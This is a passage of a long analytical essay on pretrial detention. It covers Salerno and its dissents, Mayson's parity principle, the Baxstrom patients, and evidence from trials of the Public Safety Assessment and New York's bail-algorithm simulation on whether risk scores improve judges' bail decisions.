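In his better argument, Marshall imagined a defendant whom a judge finds dangerous and a jury later acquits. The government couldn't keep holding him after the acquittal, because that would be imprisonment for crimes nobody has committed. But the law presumes him just as innocent the day before his trial as the day after his acquittal. Marshall concluded that the untried charge was being used as evidence that the defendant would soon be guilty of something else.

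An acquittal can change the forecast. If the jury thinks the witnesses to the murder plots were lying, there is less reason to fear the defendant. But a man acquitted on a technical point is also released, even though he may be as dangerous as he was before the verdict.

Marshall was also concerned by Cafaro's case. By October 1986, before the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, Cafaro had become an informant and the government had consented to his release on a $1 million bond. Marshall wrote that the danger that had required his detention "apparently vanished" once he agreed to help. Prosecutors may have believed that Cafaro was less dangerous as their informant than as Salerno's captain. But officials who can jail people on a forecast can use that power to make them cooperate.

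Justice John Paul Stevens dissented separately and was more willing to allow detention in an emergency. He found it hard to accept that the government could do nothing about a person who was virtually certain to kill a group of innocent people imminently, a situation close to the case of Cole and Reese. But he thought a pending charge should make no difference to whether someone could be detained as dangerous, because if Salerno was too dangerous to be free after his indictment, he was presumably too dangerous the week before it.

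### The same risk without a charge

Mayson develops Stevens's point into a general principle. She imagines a state that runs a risk tool on everyone who visits the motor vehicle office. The tool uses existing records, mostly criminal histories, to identify people with at least a 16% chance of arrest in the next six months, and the state jails them briefly. Most people would be appalled. But 16% was the six-month rearrest rate for defendants whom a Florida pretrial tool classed as high risk. If that chance of arrest doesn't justify jailing someone renewing a licence, it can't by itself justify jailing a defendant.

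Mayson calls this the parity principle: the state has no more authority to restrain a defendant as dangerous than to restrain an equally risky person whom nobody has accused. She thinks a high enough risk could justify detaining either person, and suggests that it would have to be at least a substantial chance of serious violence within six months. She doesn't deny that a charge is evidence of risk, but argues that once the forecast has taken the charge into account, officials can't count it again as a separate reason to detain.

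*Salerno* doesn't contradict her. The majority never compared defendants with other people, and several of the precedents it relied on involved people facing no charge. If the only test is whether public safety outweighs a person's liberty, it can be applied to anyone, charged or not.

One reply is that an arrest changes a person's status. Someone who has probably committed a serious crime may have forfeited some of his protection against restraint, or he may owe his neighbours some reassurance that he is safe. Mayson's main objection is that these arguments rely on guilt that no court has established. Fewer than 70% of felony arrests in the United States lead to a conviction. The forfeiture argument also implies, awkwardly, that a defendant charged with murder would presumably lose more of his protection than one charged with shoplifting, even where the shoplifter is more dangerous. She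 acknowledges that a version of these arguments might meet her objections, but it would have to specify which charges count and how much proof of guilt they require, and she knows of no existing system that has done so.

In another version of this reply, the legal scholar Ronald Allen and the philosopher Larry Laudan argue that a state that releases a dangerous person from custody is directly responsible for what he does next. Mayson answers with the example of a nurse whom officials quarantine after she treats Ebola patients. They release her, and a week later she assaults someone at home. Nobody would blame the officials, because they had no right to keep her. The state can be at fault for releasing a defendant only if it was entitled to hold him, which is the point in dispute.

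The state does save money by not having to find and seize someone already under arrest, and Mayson estimates how much. Using published estimates, she puts the cost of holding ten felony defendants until trial at $403,000. If each had a 10% chance of committing an aggravated assault, detaining them would prevent one assault, which would cost the victim and society about $120,000. Arresting ten people not already in custody would add about $9,000 to the cost of detention. On these figures, detention pays for itself at a risk of 33.6% for defendants and 34.4% for everyone else. The estimates are rough, especially for the value of a person's freedom, but arrest costs so little compared with months in jail that the difference between the two thresholds would probably stay small.

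Mayson gives less weight to the danger of letting officials detain people without a charge. A charge limits whom officials can consider for detention, and they must convict the person or release him by the end of the case. Mayson replies that cases can drag on for years, so a fixed time limit might protect people better. That is true, but she also accepts that systems of preventive detention tend to grow, and one covering the whole population would have more room to do so. This seems a good reason not to extend detention to visitors at the motor vehicle office, but it doesn't justify jailing the defendant while they go free.

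#### Quarantine

Supporters of detention can also compare it to quarantine, in which the state confines people who have done nothing wrong because they may harm others. But health officials quarantine anyone who has been exposed, whether or not the police have charged them with anything. If jailing dangerous people is like quarantine, Mayson is right that the charge is irrelevant.

Quarantine and pretrial detention also differ in ways that make detention harder to justify. A defendant can decide not to rob anyone, but an infected person can't decide not to be contagious. Quarantine normally ends when the person can no longer pass on the disease, while pretrial detention lasts until the case is over, even if the danger has passed. Mayson raises the possibility, proposed by some scholars, of paying all pretrial detainees for their lost liberty. A state that sincerely regarded them as innocent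 people making a sacrifice for public safety would find it hard to refuse them payment.

#### The court's own business

A court may also jail a defendant who is likely to flee or threaten witnesses, because it has to be able to hold trials. Marshall and Mayson both accept this. But Mayson points out that courts can also detain reluctant witnesses, who are accused of nothing, so the power seems to come from the needs of the trial rather than from any reduced right to liberty for defendants. An unrelated burglary by the defendant would harm its victim, but it wouldn't prevent the trial.

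This reply therefore works for flight and witness tampering but not for crime in general. It also suggests that the two PSA scales have different standing, because Cole's score for missing court concerns something the court has a special interest in preventing, whereas his score for new arrest concerns something the state wants to prevent everyone from doing. Missing a hearing, however, is often much less serious than fleeing.

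### The Baxstrom patients

Stevens and Mayson both allow that a great enough danger could justify jailing someone, so it matters how well officials can recognise such a danger. Detention usually hides their mistakes, but a 1966 Supreme Court ruling, *Baxstrom v. Herold*, made it possible to check their judgment in almost a thousand cases.

Johnnie Baxstrom reached the end of his prison sentence in New York in 1961, but the state kept him in a high-security hospital for mentally ill prisoners. The court ruled that New York had denied him equal protection of the laws because it had given him fewer safeguards than other people facing commitment to a mental hospital. The state then had to transfer everyone it was holding in the same way to ordinary mental hospitals, which could release them. Rappeport reports in *A Response to "Implications from the Baxstrom Experience"* that Baxstrom died after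 prolonged epileptic seizures less than a month after his release.

Researchers followed 967 of the transferred patients for four and a half years. Steadman, in *Employing Psychiatric Predictions of Dangerous Behavior*, writes that New York had considered them among its most dangerous mental patients, and that they had spent an average of 14 years in prisons and secure hospitals. After the transfer, 20% of them assaulted someone, counting attacks that caused no injury but not acts of self-defence. Only 24 returned to a secure hospital. *The Community Adjustment and Criminal Activity of the Baxstrom Patients* (1972) reports that after four years about half were in ordinary mental hospitals, 27% were living in the community and 14% had died.

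The state had therefore held about four harmless people for every one who turned out violent. The true ratio could be somewhat lower, since hospital staff were still supervising many of the patients and may have prevented some attacks. Many were also middle-aged by 1966 and may have been more dangerous when they were first locked up, but that would hardly excuse New York for continuing to treat them as dangerous.

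The researchers looked for facts that would have identified which of the 98 patients who reached the community became violent. The best combination was being under 50 and having a relatively serious criminal record. Of the 36 people who fit this description, 11 became violent, compared with 3 of the other 62. Detaining the 36 would have prevented nearly 80% of the violent patients from hurting anyone outside, but it would also have confined 25 people who did no such harm. This rule was wrong 28 times, whereas predicting that nobody would be violent would have been wrong 14 times. Even this count makes the rule look more accurate than it is, because the researchers chose the dividing lines after seeing the results.

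A later study compared two groups of New York defendants who were mentally unfit to stand trial. Court-appointed psychiatrists had rated one group dangerous and the other not dangerous. Of those who reached the community during the three-year follow-up, 14% of the "dangerous" group were arrested for a violent crime, against 16% of the others. The ratings apparently did not predict violence.

A team in Massachusetts reported much better results. Of the patients its staff thought safe to release, 8% committed another violent offence, compared with 35% of those released by courts against its advice. Steadman objects that the team hadn't shown that the two groups had been free for the same length of time, so the second may have had longer to offend. Even if the comparison was fair, nearly two out of three patients in the group judged dangerous did not commit another violent offence.

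Psychiatrists made these judgments, and today's statistical tools do rank people better than chance. The Supreme Court became more sceptical about psychiatrists than Rehnquist had been about prediction in general. In a reply to Steadman, Mossman quotes the Court's flat statement in a 1993 case that psychiatrists' predictions of violence by the mentally ill "are inaccurate". But the New York patients remained locked up for years without anyone noticing the errors, and a better tool wouldn't necessarily change that. Steadman remarks that the public had few chances to observe the people psychiatrists wrongly called dangerous. When a released patient killed someone, however, newspapers reported it.

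### The law in 2026

The provisions at issue in *Salerno*, now in the U.S. Code under *Release or detention of a defendant pending trial*, apply only to federal cases. States handle most prosecutions under their own rules. In many states, people still stay in jail because they can't pay bail, often without any finding that they are dangerous. Mayson (2020) examines what would follow if courts treated unaffordable bail as a detention order. Courts would then have to justify holding the defendant instead of just setting an amount.

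In January 2017, after amending its constitution, New Jersey largely replaced cash bail with supervised release and detention hearings. It uses the PSA to help sort defendants. In *Dangerous Defendants*, Mayson reported that the new rules allowed judges to detain someone based on the resulting recommendation alone. In an early evaluation of the PSA in Kentucky, 8.6% of people with the violence flag were arrested for a violent crime within six months. A judge who jailed someone on the recommendation alone would have held the hearing that *Salerno* calls for, but the hearing would have added little to the forecast.

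Illinois went further in September 2023 and became the first state to abolish cash bail completely. Prosecutors who want someone detained must persuade a judge, and the law forbids judges to deny release solely on the basis of a risk tool.

The federal government has since turned against such reforms. In an August 2025 executive order, President Trump directed the attorney general to list the states and localities that had substantially eliminated cash bail for crimes posing a clear threat to public safety, and directed federal agencies to identify funding they could suspend or end in those places. In a second order, for Washington, D.C., he directed officials to pursue federal charges and pretrial detention where possible. The first order treats cash bail as a protection for the public, but bail keeps a dangerous defendant in jail only if he can't raise the money. Salerno, the boss of the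 Genovese family, could probably have raised a large sum, and the government needed a detention hearing to hold him.

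## Giving judges a risk score: the Public Safety Assessment

Salerno had a hearing with lawyers, witnesses and wiretap evidence. Most people arrested in the United States instead have a short first appearance, where a judge decides whether to release them and on what terms. In dozens of places, that judge now has a printout from the PSA, the tool that scored Cole. Its supporters hoped that knowing the risks would help judges make better decisions while leaving those decisions to them. In randomised trials since then, judges made much the same decisions with the printout as without it.

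### How the points add up

The nine facts feed three separate totals. NACDL's *PSA Scoring Grids*, a chart from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, gives the points for each fact. If Cole has never served a sentence in jail or prison, his points are:

| Fact about Cole | Missing court | New arrest | Violence flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 24 | not used | 0 | not used |
| Current charge isn't violent | not used | not used | 0 |
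| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed hearing in the past two years | 2 | 1 | not used |
| Total | 4 | 5 | 2 |

Cole's totals for missing court and new arrest both convert to scores of 4. He has too few points for the violence flag, which requires at least 4. A violent current charge would have added 2 points towards the flag, or 3 if he were under 21.

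Three of Cole's five points for new arrest come from the pending charge, which is unproven but counts three times as much as his conviction. This weighting may be statistically sound, but if prosecutors later drop the charge, it will already have raised the score the judge saw. If Cole had been 22, he would have had two more points and a score of 5, which in Calaveras County would have moved him up a release level.

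APPR requires every report to show all nine facts and all three results, and forbids courts to merge the results into one number. A defence lawyer can therefore spot a listed conviction that belongs to somebody else, and the judge can see whether the main risk is a missed hearing or a new arrest. That distinction is useful because a text-message reminder may get someone to court but is unlikely to prevent a robbery.

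### The same score under two tables

Brandt, another invented defendant, is 45 and has no criminal record. Police have arrested him for first-degree assault. He scores 1 on both scales and gets no violence flag, because a violent charge alone adds only 2 points, too few to trigger it. In the places whose records the designers used to build and check the tool, about 90% of people who scored 1 on a scale avoided the outcome it predicts.

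One county uses a plain grid, which puts Brandt on the lowest release level. He promises to come back and gets reminders of his court dates. The county next door uses the same grid, but its local team added a rule that anyone facing a serious violent charge goes on the highest level, whatever the score. The advice there is frequent check-ins and perhaps an electronic monitor. APPR uses a defendant much like Brandt to explain why many places add such a rule, and leaves the choice to each place.

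The second county may have a good reason for its rule. The PSA estimates how likely an arrest is, not how badly someone would be hurt, and a small chance of a killing might justify more caution than a large chance of shoplifting. But the team could have written the same rule because they felt that a man accused of something terrible shouldn't go home with only a reminder, which is closer to punishing him for the charge.

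The stricter conditions also might not help. APPR reports that reminders improve court appearance by roughly 30% to 50%, but that research on monitoring is mixed. In two studies, monitoring people who were already likely to succeed had no effect on their court appearance or made it worse. So Brandt could wear a monitor because of a local policy and be no more likely to come to court.

A risk tool's recommendation can change even when the risk it measures does not, as happened in US immigration detention. In 2013 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) introduced its Risk Classification Assessment nationally, software that rated each arrested immigrant's danger to the public and risk of flight, then recommended detention or release. Reuters reported in 2018 that ICE had altered the software in 2017 so that it could no longer recommend release. According to ICE records that the New York Civil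 Liberties Union obtained, the agency's New York office released about 47% of the people it rated low risk between 2013 and mid-2017, and about 3% over the next two years. Both figures cover only people ICE rated low risk, so a rise in measured risk doesn't explain the drop. In 2018 an officer could truthfully have told a detainee's family that the tool didn't recommend release, but that was true of every detainee and so gave the family no information about theirs.

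### The Dane County trial

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) tested the PSA in a controlled experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, reported in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated scores for everyone who came to a first appearance. They gave the judge a printout with the scores, the facts behind them and a recommendation if the case number ended in an even digit, and withheld it if the number ended in an odd digit. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence and nobody else knew which was coming next, so prosecutors couldn't steer a case into either group.

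Court commissioners, the judicial officers who handle first appearances in Dane County, made the bail decisions. In every case they had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes the lawyers told them about the defendant's job, family or record. They chose between a signature bond, a promise to return with no money up front, and cash bail, which the defendant has to deposit before going home. The county's table recommended one or the other.

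*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) is an interim analysis of 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases enrolled in the trial. The researchers present the results to illustrate their method, not as the trial's final findings. The percentages below are calculated from their case counts.

| | Printout withheld | Printout shown |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
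| Cash bail when the tool recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who had the printout followed it 70% of the time. That figure overstates the tool's influence, because commissioners made the recommended decision in 69.9% of cases when they didn't have the printout. Most agreement came from the tool and the commissioners reaching the same answer separately. Seeing the printout raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points and barely changed how many people had to post cash. Commissioners became a little harsher with people the tool rated badly and a little gentler with everyone else.

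#### Counting mistakes that nobody can see

To find out whether the decisions got better, the researchers had to count two kinds of mistake: giving a signature bond to someone who then missed court or was arrested again, and demanding cash from someone who would have done neither without it. They could observe only the first kind, because nobody knows how a person who had to post cash would have acted on a signature bond.

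Randomisation solves much of this problem. Suppose each half of the trial contains 700 people who would behave well on a signature bond. Commissioners with the printout give signature bonds to 600 of them, and commissioners without it to 580. That leaves 100 people with needless cash bail in the first half and 120 in the second. The researchers don't know that the total is 700, but random assignment makes it about the same in both halves. They can count the 600 and the 580, so the difference of 20 must also be the difference in needless cash bail. The method assumes that the printout affected defendants only through the bail decision, and not, for example, because a commissioner warned someone about a high score.

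Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of mistake for missed hearings, new arrests or new violent arrests. Commissioners who saw the recommendation also did not become noticeably better at judging when to depart from it. In an early analysis, Imai and colleagues found what they called only suggestive evidence that the printout made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-scoring men, and just one defendant in five was a woman.

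The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, January 2024), found a new-arrest rate of 28% with the printout and 27% without it. Time in jail before the case ended didn't change significantly, and neither did measures of racial fairness. The county had hoped the printout would improve all of these, but the trial detected no improvement and no harm.

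#### What a null result can show

The trial is good evidence that giving these commissioners the printout made no large difference to what defendants went on to do, but it can't rule out a small one. If the 1,891 interim cases were about 40% of the total, each half of the full trial had roughly 2,400 cases. A little over a quarter of the cases involved a new arrest. At that rate, chance alone can easily produce a gap of one or two percentage points between the halves, so a real improvement of one point could have gone unnoticed.

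Seeing the score changed some of the commissioners' decisions, but outcomes didn't change with them. Among people who scored 5 for risk of new arrest, the commissioners gave signature bonds to 45% when they saw the printout and 58% when they didn't, usually setting bail of $500 or less instead.

Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call their current best guess. One is that the PSA sorted people poorly in Dane County, where the rate of missed hearings rose only modestly from the lowest scores to the highest. The other is that bail made little difference to how defendants behaved. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail, and that the rest would act the same way on either.

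If that estimate is roughly right, the trial had little chance of finding an effect. Suppose the printout changed the decision for six in every hundred defendants, and five in every hundred would respond to such a change. If the two groups overlap only by chance, about three defendants in a thousand would behave differently, which is too few for a trial of this size to detect. A much more accurate score wouldn't have helped unless it also identified the people whom bail would influence.

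Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Triage Score* that a risk score is the wrong kind of information for choosing what to do, because it describes only what will happen if the judge does nothing. They sort defendants into four groups. Some would stay out of trouble with or without cash bail, some would be arrested again either way, some would be arrested again only without bail, and some only with it, perhaps because they would lose a job during a few weeks in jail. Two people with identical scores can belong to different groups, and the judge should treat them differently. The PSA doesn't try to tell these groups apart. The paper doesn't build a tool that does, and one would be hard to build because nobody ever sees the same person both with bail and without it.

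Because the printout combined scores with a recommendation, the trial also can't show whether commissioners responded to the estimate of risk or simply to the county's view of what they ought to do. In addition, the same commissioners handled cases with and without the printout. If months of using the tool taught them to assess defendants as it does, they would have done so even in cases without a printout, and the trial would understate the tool's influence. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulated judges and the Dane County data to examine how biases in judges' responses can shift the estimated effect.

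#### The opposite starting point in Utah

Imai and colleagues analyse a second trial of the PSA, in four Utah counties, where the judges were much tougher than the tool's recommendations. Judges demanded cash bail against a recommendation of release in 52.7% of all cases without the printout and 46.1% with it. Overall agreement with the recommendation rose from about 42% to 48%, nearly the same shift as in Dane County.

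Here the shift made judges more lenient overall, and release without bail rose from about 18% of cases to 24%. When commissioners in Dane County disagreed with the tool, it had usually recommended cash bail and they had decided against it. The PSA seems to move judges slightly towards what the local table recommends, so whether it makes a court harsher or more lenient depends on how its judges were deciding before.

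The Utah judges also had less information, because they decided from a file, with no hearing and nobody to speak for the defendant. A judge there would have seen that Cole missed last year's hearing, but his lawyer couldn't have explained that he was in hospital at the time.

### Kentucky's default

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score in every bail decision, and it made release without up-front money the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. A judge who wanted to demand money from one of these defendants had to give a reason. Kentucky used its own tool at first and switched to the PSA in 2013.

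Megan Stevenson followed more than a million cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). The law sharply changed the kind of bail that judges set, but it only slightly increased the share of defendants who got out of jail, presumably because many defendants would have managed to pay bail anyway. Missed hearings and new arrests also rose somewhat. The changes then faded as judges went back to their old habits, even though the law was still in force and judges still received the scores. Having to give a reason for an override apparently isn't much of an obstacle once a judge is used to it.

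Alex Albright studied which defendants received the overrides in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019). Among defendants with moderate scores, judges were more likely to demand money from Black defendants than from similar white defendants. Judges in whiter counties also changed their practice more than judges elsewhere. White defendants gained more from the new default for both reasons. Stevenson found no effect on racial gaps in detention itself after allowing for different regional trends. The two findings are compatible because Albright studied the first bail decision and Stevenson studied who ended up in jail.

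An unbiased score wouldn't have prevented this gap, because it arose when judges used their discretion on people with the same rating. A legislature could close it by forbidding overrides, but then judges couldn't act on anything the score leaves out.

### Judges who beat the tool

Whether judges should keep the power to override the tool depends partly on how well they use it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, using bail cases that a court had assigned to judges at random. Random assignment gives each judge a similar mix of defendants, so the judges can be compared with one another and with the tool. A judge does better than the tool if she releases as many people as it would and fewer of them go on to miss court or be arrested.

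In the 2023 version of the paper, 90% of the judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The sample had only 62 judges, so the 10% who did better than the tool were about six people.

According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the better and weaker judges both looked beyond the score, but the better ones seem to have known which other facts mattered. Angelova and colleagues collected facts from the case files that the tool didn't use, such as homelessness, an out-of-state address, aggravating circumstances and a pretrial officer's advice. Adding these facts helped to predict the better judges' decisions, which suggests that those judges were using them. The better judges were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people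 from out of state, although an out-of-state address did little to predict who would get into trouble.

This appears to conflict with the Dane County findings, but the two studies tested different things. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following every recommendation in Dane County would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioners' own decisions did, which suggests the commissioners' overrides were useful. That result reflects the county's recommendations, including its choice of how much risk to tolerate. Angelova and colleagues held the number of releases fixed and compared how well judges and the algorithm chose whom to release. A tool can rank defendants better than most judges do and still give bad advice if the local team makes the table that turns scores into recommendations too harsh.

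A court could respond by letting only its best judges override the tool. That would probably reduce mistakes, if the court could reliably identify those judges from the limited number of cases each has decided. But it would also make a judge's power over a defendant depend on her forecasting record, which would commit Estlund's expert/boss fallacy.

### Too much weight or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's advice too much weight, even when other evidence contradicts it. Legal scholars have worried that risk scores would lead judges to do this. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find little sign of it. Judges often override risk tools, and the influence of a sentencing tool in Virginia shrank over time, as the influence of risk scores did in Kentucky. In one laboratory experiment they review, people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's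 advice.

This is reassuring about judges as a group, but a judge could override the tool in a third of her cases and still defer to it in the few where the file shows that it is wrong. To detect that, researchers would need to examine cases where the score is based on a mistaken record, or where the police report describes a danger that the nine facts miss. Neither the trials nor the Kentucky studies did so. Dane County's commissioners did become stricter with people who had a 5 for new arrest, and if Griffin and colleagues are right that the scores sorted people poorly there, the commissioners were relying on a weak predictor. They could hardly have known this, because the county learned how the tool performed locally only after the trial.

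Most of the evidence suggests a different problem, which is that judges have no consistent way of using the score. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) asked eight sitting state judges to think aloud while they read recommendations that came with explanations, such as that the score would have been lower if the defendant had no pending charge. At first the judges took these changes for facts about the defendant. Once they understood that the changes were hypothetical, they ignored them, because their job was to decide about the actual person. The judges also gave varied reasons for following or ignoring the basic recommendation.

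Judges have therefore received fairly limited information. A judge gets the scores and the local team's suggestion. Unless the county adds them, she doesn't get the local rate of missed hearings for people with that score or any estimate of whether bail would change that rate. In Dane County and Utah, judges were free to disregard everything they were given, and on balance the printout changed only about one decision in seventeen. They kept their authority, but largely because the information made so little difference. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* still describes the scores as optional for commissioners, who need not follow them.

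## Letting an algorithm decide bail: the New York City simulation

Risk scores change few of judges' decisions, so someone who trusts the forecasts more than the judges might conclude that an algorithm should decide who goes to jail. The best evidence for this view comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), which simulated what would have happened if an algorithm had made New York City's bail decisions. "Crime" in the simulation mainly means missing a court date. At best, the algorithm would have cut crime by 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by 41.9% without increasing crime.

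### How the simulation worked

The data cover arrests in the city from November 2008 to November 2013. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) later used the same records in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*. The researchers count about 1.46 million arrests, of which about 758,000 led to a bail decision. In most of the others, the police released the person with an order to appear later, or the case ended at the first hearing. In the sample they analysed, 72% of defendants were released before trial, and 15% of those released missed a court date.

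Kleinberg and colleagues gave a computer the age, current charge and criminal record of defendants who had been free before trial, along with whether each one came back to court. They left out race. Their method, gradient boosting, builds many small decision trees, which sort people by simple questions such as whether they have missed court before. Each new tree is built to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and the forecast combines them all. The researchers then tested the forecasts on cases they had kept out of the training data.

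The simulation turned forecasts into decisions by ranking defendants by risk and jailing the riskiest first. At the rates above, judges jail 280 of every 1,000 defendants and release 720, of whom about 109 miss court. If the algorithm jails a different 280, about 82 miss court. Or the city can keep the number who miss court at about 109 and jail only 163 people. These are the best cases, and a city could also choose something in between.

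Judges left room for improvement because they often released people the algorithm rated very risky. They released nearly half of the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released missed court.

The researchers forecast missed hearings because New York law at the time told judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court. They also found that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while narrowing racial gaps in jailing. But the 24.7% reduction is in missed hearings, and a voter who took it to mean a quarter fewer robberies would badly overestimate the benefit to the city.

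### What the jailed defendants would have done

Court records show how many people missed court after judges released them. The number who would have missed court under the algorithm is harder to estimate, because it would have released some people whom the judges jailed, and nobody knows whether those people would have returned to court. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system come from the system it is supposed to improve.

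Guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved from similar people whom judges released can produce errors. Suppose two 20-year-olds have identical records, and the judge releases the one whose parents are in the courtroom but jails the one who came alone. The data show only that the first man returned to court, so the algorithm rates both as safe. If the parents' presence does predict that a defendant will return, the algorithm will release people the judge was right to jail. But the judge may have been reacting to something irrelevant. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that a defendant's demeanour or the judge's own tiredness can influence her forecast without improving it.

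The headline figures depend on guesses of this kind. Kleinberg and colleagues have stronger evidence from the differences between judges. The city assigned cases to judges roughly at random within each courtroom and shift, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. Suppose lenient judges release 85 of every 100 defendants, and 14 of those released miss court. Strict judges release 70, and 11 miss court. The researchers can start with the 85 people the lenient judges released and have the algorithm jail the 15 it ranks as riskiest. That leaves 70 people free, the same number as under the strict judges, and the researchers know from the records which of them missed court. If only 8 did, compared with 11 under the strict judges, the algorithm chose better than those judges.

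The numbers in this example are invented, but the real comparison also favoured the algorithm. It could have matched the strict judges' reduction in missed hearings while jailing about half as many additional people as they did.

This test doesn't require guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, but it also can't show how defendants whom even the lenient judges held would behave. A plan to cut jailing by 41.9% would probably have to release some of them. The evidence is therefore stronger that strict judges jail the wrong people than that the city could safely cut jailing by that much.

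### Mistakes at the extremes

A judge who departs from the algorithm may have information it lacks, or she may care about something besides missed hearings. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) develops a test that allows for both possibilities. Suppose a judge releases some high-risk defendants, who go on to miss court 40% of the time. She also jails some low-risk defendants of the same race and age group, and the records of more lenient judges show that at most 20% of them would have missed court. However much she dislikes missed hearings or needless jailing, she would have done better to jail some of the first group and release some of the second. Private information can't explain her choices either, because good information would have helped her avoid this result.

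Rambachan and Ludwig applied the test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases. After a correction for the number of judges tested, at least five of them (20%) made systematic mistakes. These judges treated safe and risky defendants as more alike than they were. Their worst mistakes all concerned people in the safest fifth or the riskiest fifth, and most involved Black defendants. Every judge passed the test for defendants in the middle of the risk range.

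The test assumes that judges care about only a few facts for their own sake, such as race and age, which the researchers specify. If a judge releases married defendants out of concern for their families, and those defendants miss court more often, the test may count those releases as mistakes. The results were similar under several sets of assumptions, but the records don't include marital status, so the researchers couldn't rule this out.

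These findings support letting an algorithm decide only the cases at the two extremes and leaving the rest to the judge. Rambachan estimates that replacing judges where they make systematic mistakes is at least as good as leaving them in charge. Replacing the same judges in all their cases helped at most of the values that Rambachan and Ludwig tried for the harm of a needless detention, but over a wide middle range it brought no improvement or made things worse. They describe replacement as a thought exercise and expect judges to keep the final decision. They also warn that New York changed its bail rules substantially in 2019, so today's judges may make different mistakes.

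Releasing the safest defendants and jailing the riskiest also raise different questions of authority. The algorithm would free safe defendants whom some judges jail for no good reason. A legislature could order their release without a hearing, since it would be giving up a power over them. The riskiest defendants would be jailed without the chance to contest the forecast, which is a chance *Salerno* treated as an important safeguard. A county could therefore let the algorithm release people but never detain them. It would lose some of the simulated gain, but nobody would go to jail without a judge's decision.

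### A tool that was harsher than the judges

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that in Dane County, by contrast, following every PSA recommendation would have led to more needless cash bail. No court in the county ever relied on the PSA alone, so they calculated the best and worst outcomes it could have had. They also evaluated letting a large language model decide, and it too did worse than the humans.

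The algorithm did better than judges in New York and worse in Dane County, Wisconsin, but probably not because it forecast much more accurately in New York. Rambachan and Ludwig's own model of New York defendants had an AUC of 0.69, well within the range for older tools. But Kleinberg and colleagues held either the jailing rate or the rate of missed hearings at the judges' level, whereas the Dane County result also depends on how readily the county's table called for cash bail.

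A legislature that voted to replace judges would be adopting a particular tool and table, and the tool might be more like Wisconsin's than the one in the New York simulation. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that comparisons between human and machine forecasts have produced mixed results.

Language models may weaken one of the best arguments for letting judges decide, which is that judges notice things missing from the records. Laqueur and Copus (2026), in *Computational Clinical Judgment*, had seven language models assess prisoners' risk of rearrest from the transcripts of 113 parole hearings. GPT-5 had not been trained for the task, but it beat a statistical model trained on 4,000 cases with 91 recorded facts about each. A sample of 113 is small, and a parole hearing provides much more to read than a short bail hearing. Still, a system that can read what people said in court can use some of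 the information the older tools missed. Future models may well forecast better than most judges with the same evidence.

### What the algorithm cannot supply

Better forecasts would improve the ranking, but someone would still have to decide how risky a person must be before he goes to jail. A simple rule compares the harms:

detain if *p* × *C* > *D*

Here *p* is the forecast probability of the crime, *C* is the harm the crime would do, and *D* is the harm of detention. The threshold is therefore *D* divided by *C*. If the crime is five times as bad as the detention, the rule is to jail anyone with more than a 20% chance of committing it. If the crime is only twice as bad, the threshold is 50%. Cole's chance of a new arrest is 32%, so a county using the first ratio would jail him and a county using the second would release him.

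The data can't settle the ratio of *C* to *D*, and people can also disagree about what *D* means. The rule counts jail as a harm to everyone held, including people who would have offended. If it counted only the harm to people who wouldn't have offended, the threshold would fall from one in five to one in six when *C* is five times *D*. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson reject this discount in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*. They argue that the law doesn't allow the state to punish people before trial, so the state must count the harm to every detainee in full.

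Stevenson and Mayson tried to measure the ratio with a survey that asked people whether they would rather be the victim of a crime or spend time in jail, so respondents had to consider the harm of jail as if it were their own. The median respondent thought a month in jail was about as bad as a serious assault. If that is right, *C* equals *D*, and detaining someone for a month is worthwhile only if it is certain to prevent such an assault. Stevenson and Mayson conclude that no existing tool can identify people dangerous enough to detain.

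People who have never been in jail may misjudge how bad it is, and people can disagree widely even when their answers are summarized by a single median. The result also depends on the crime. If a killing is a hundred times as bad as a month in jail, the rule would jail anyone with more than a 1% chance of killing someone that month, although about 99 in every 100 people near that line would kill nobody. Many people who find the rule sensible for assault would hesitate to apply it in this case. Their hesitation suggests they don't think reducing total harm is always enough to justify jailing someone, and a better estimate of *C* wouldn't change their minds.

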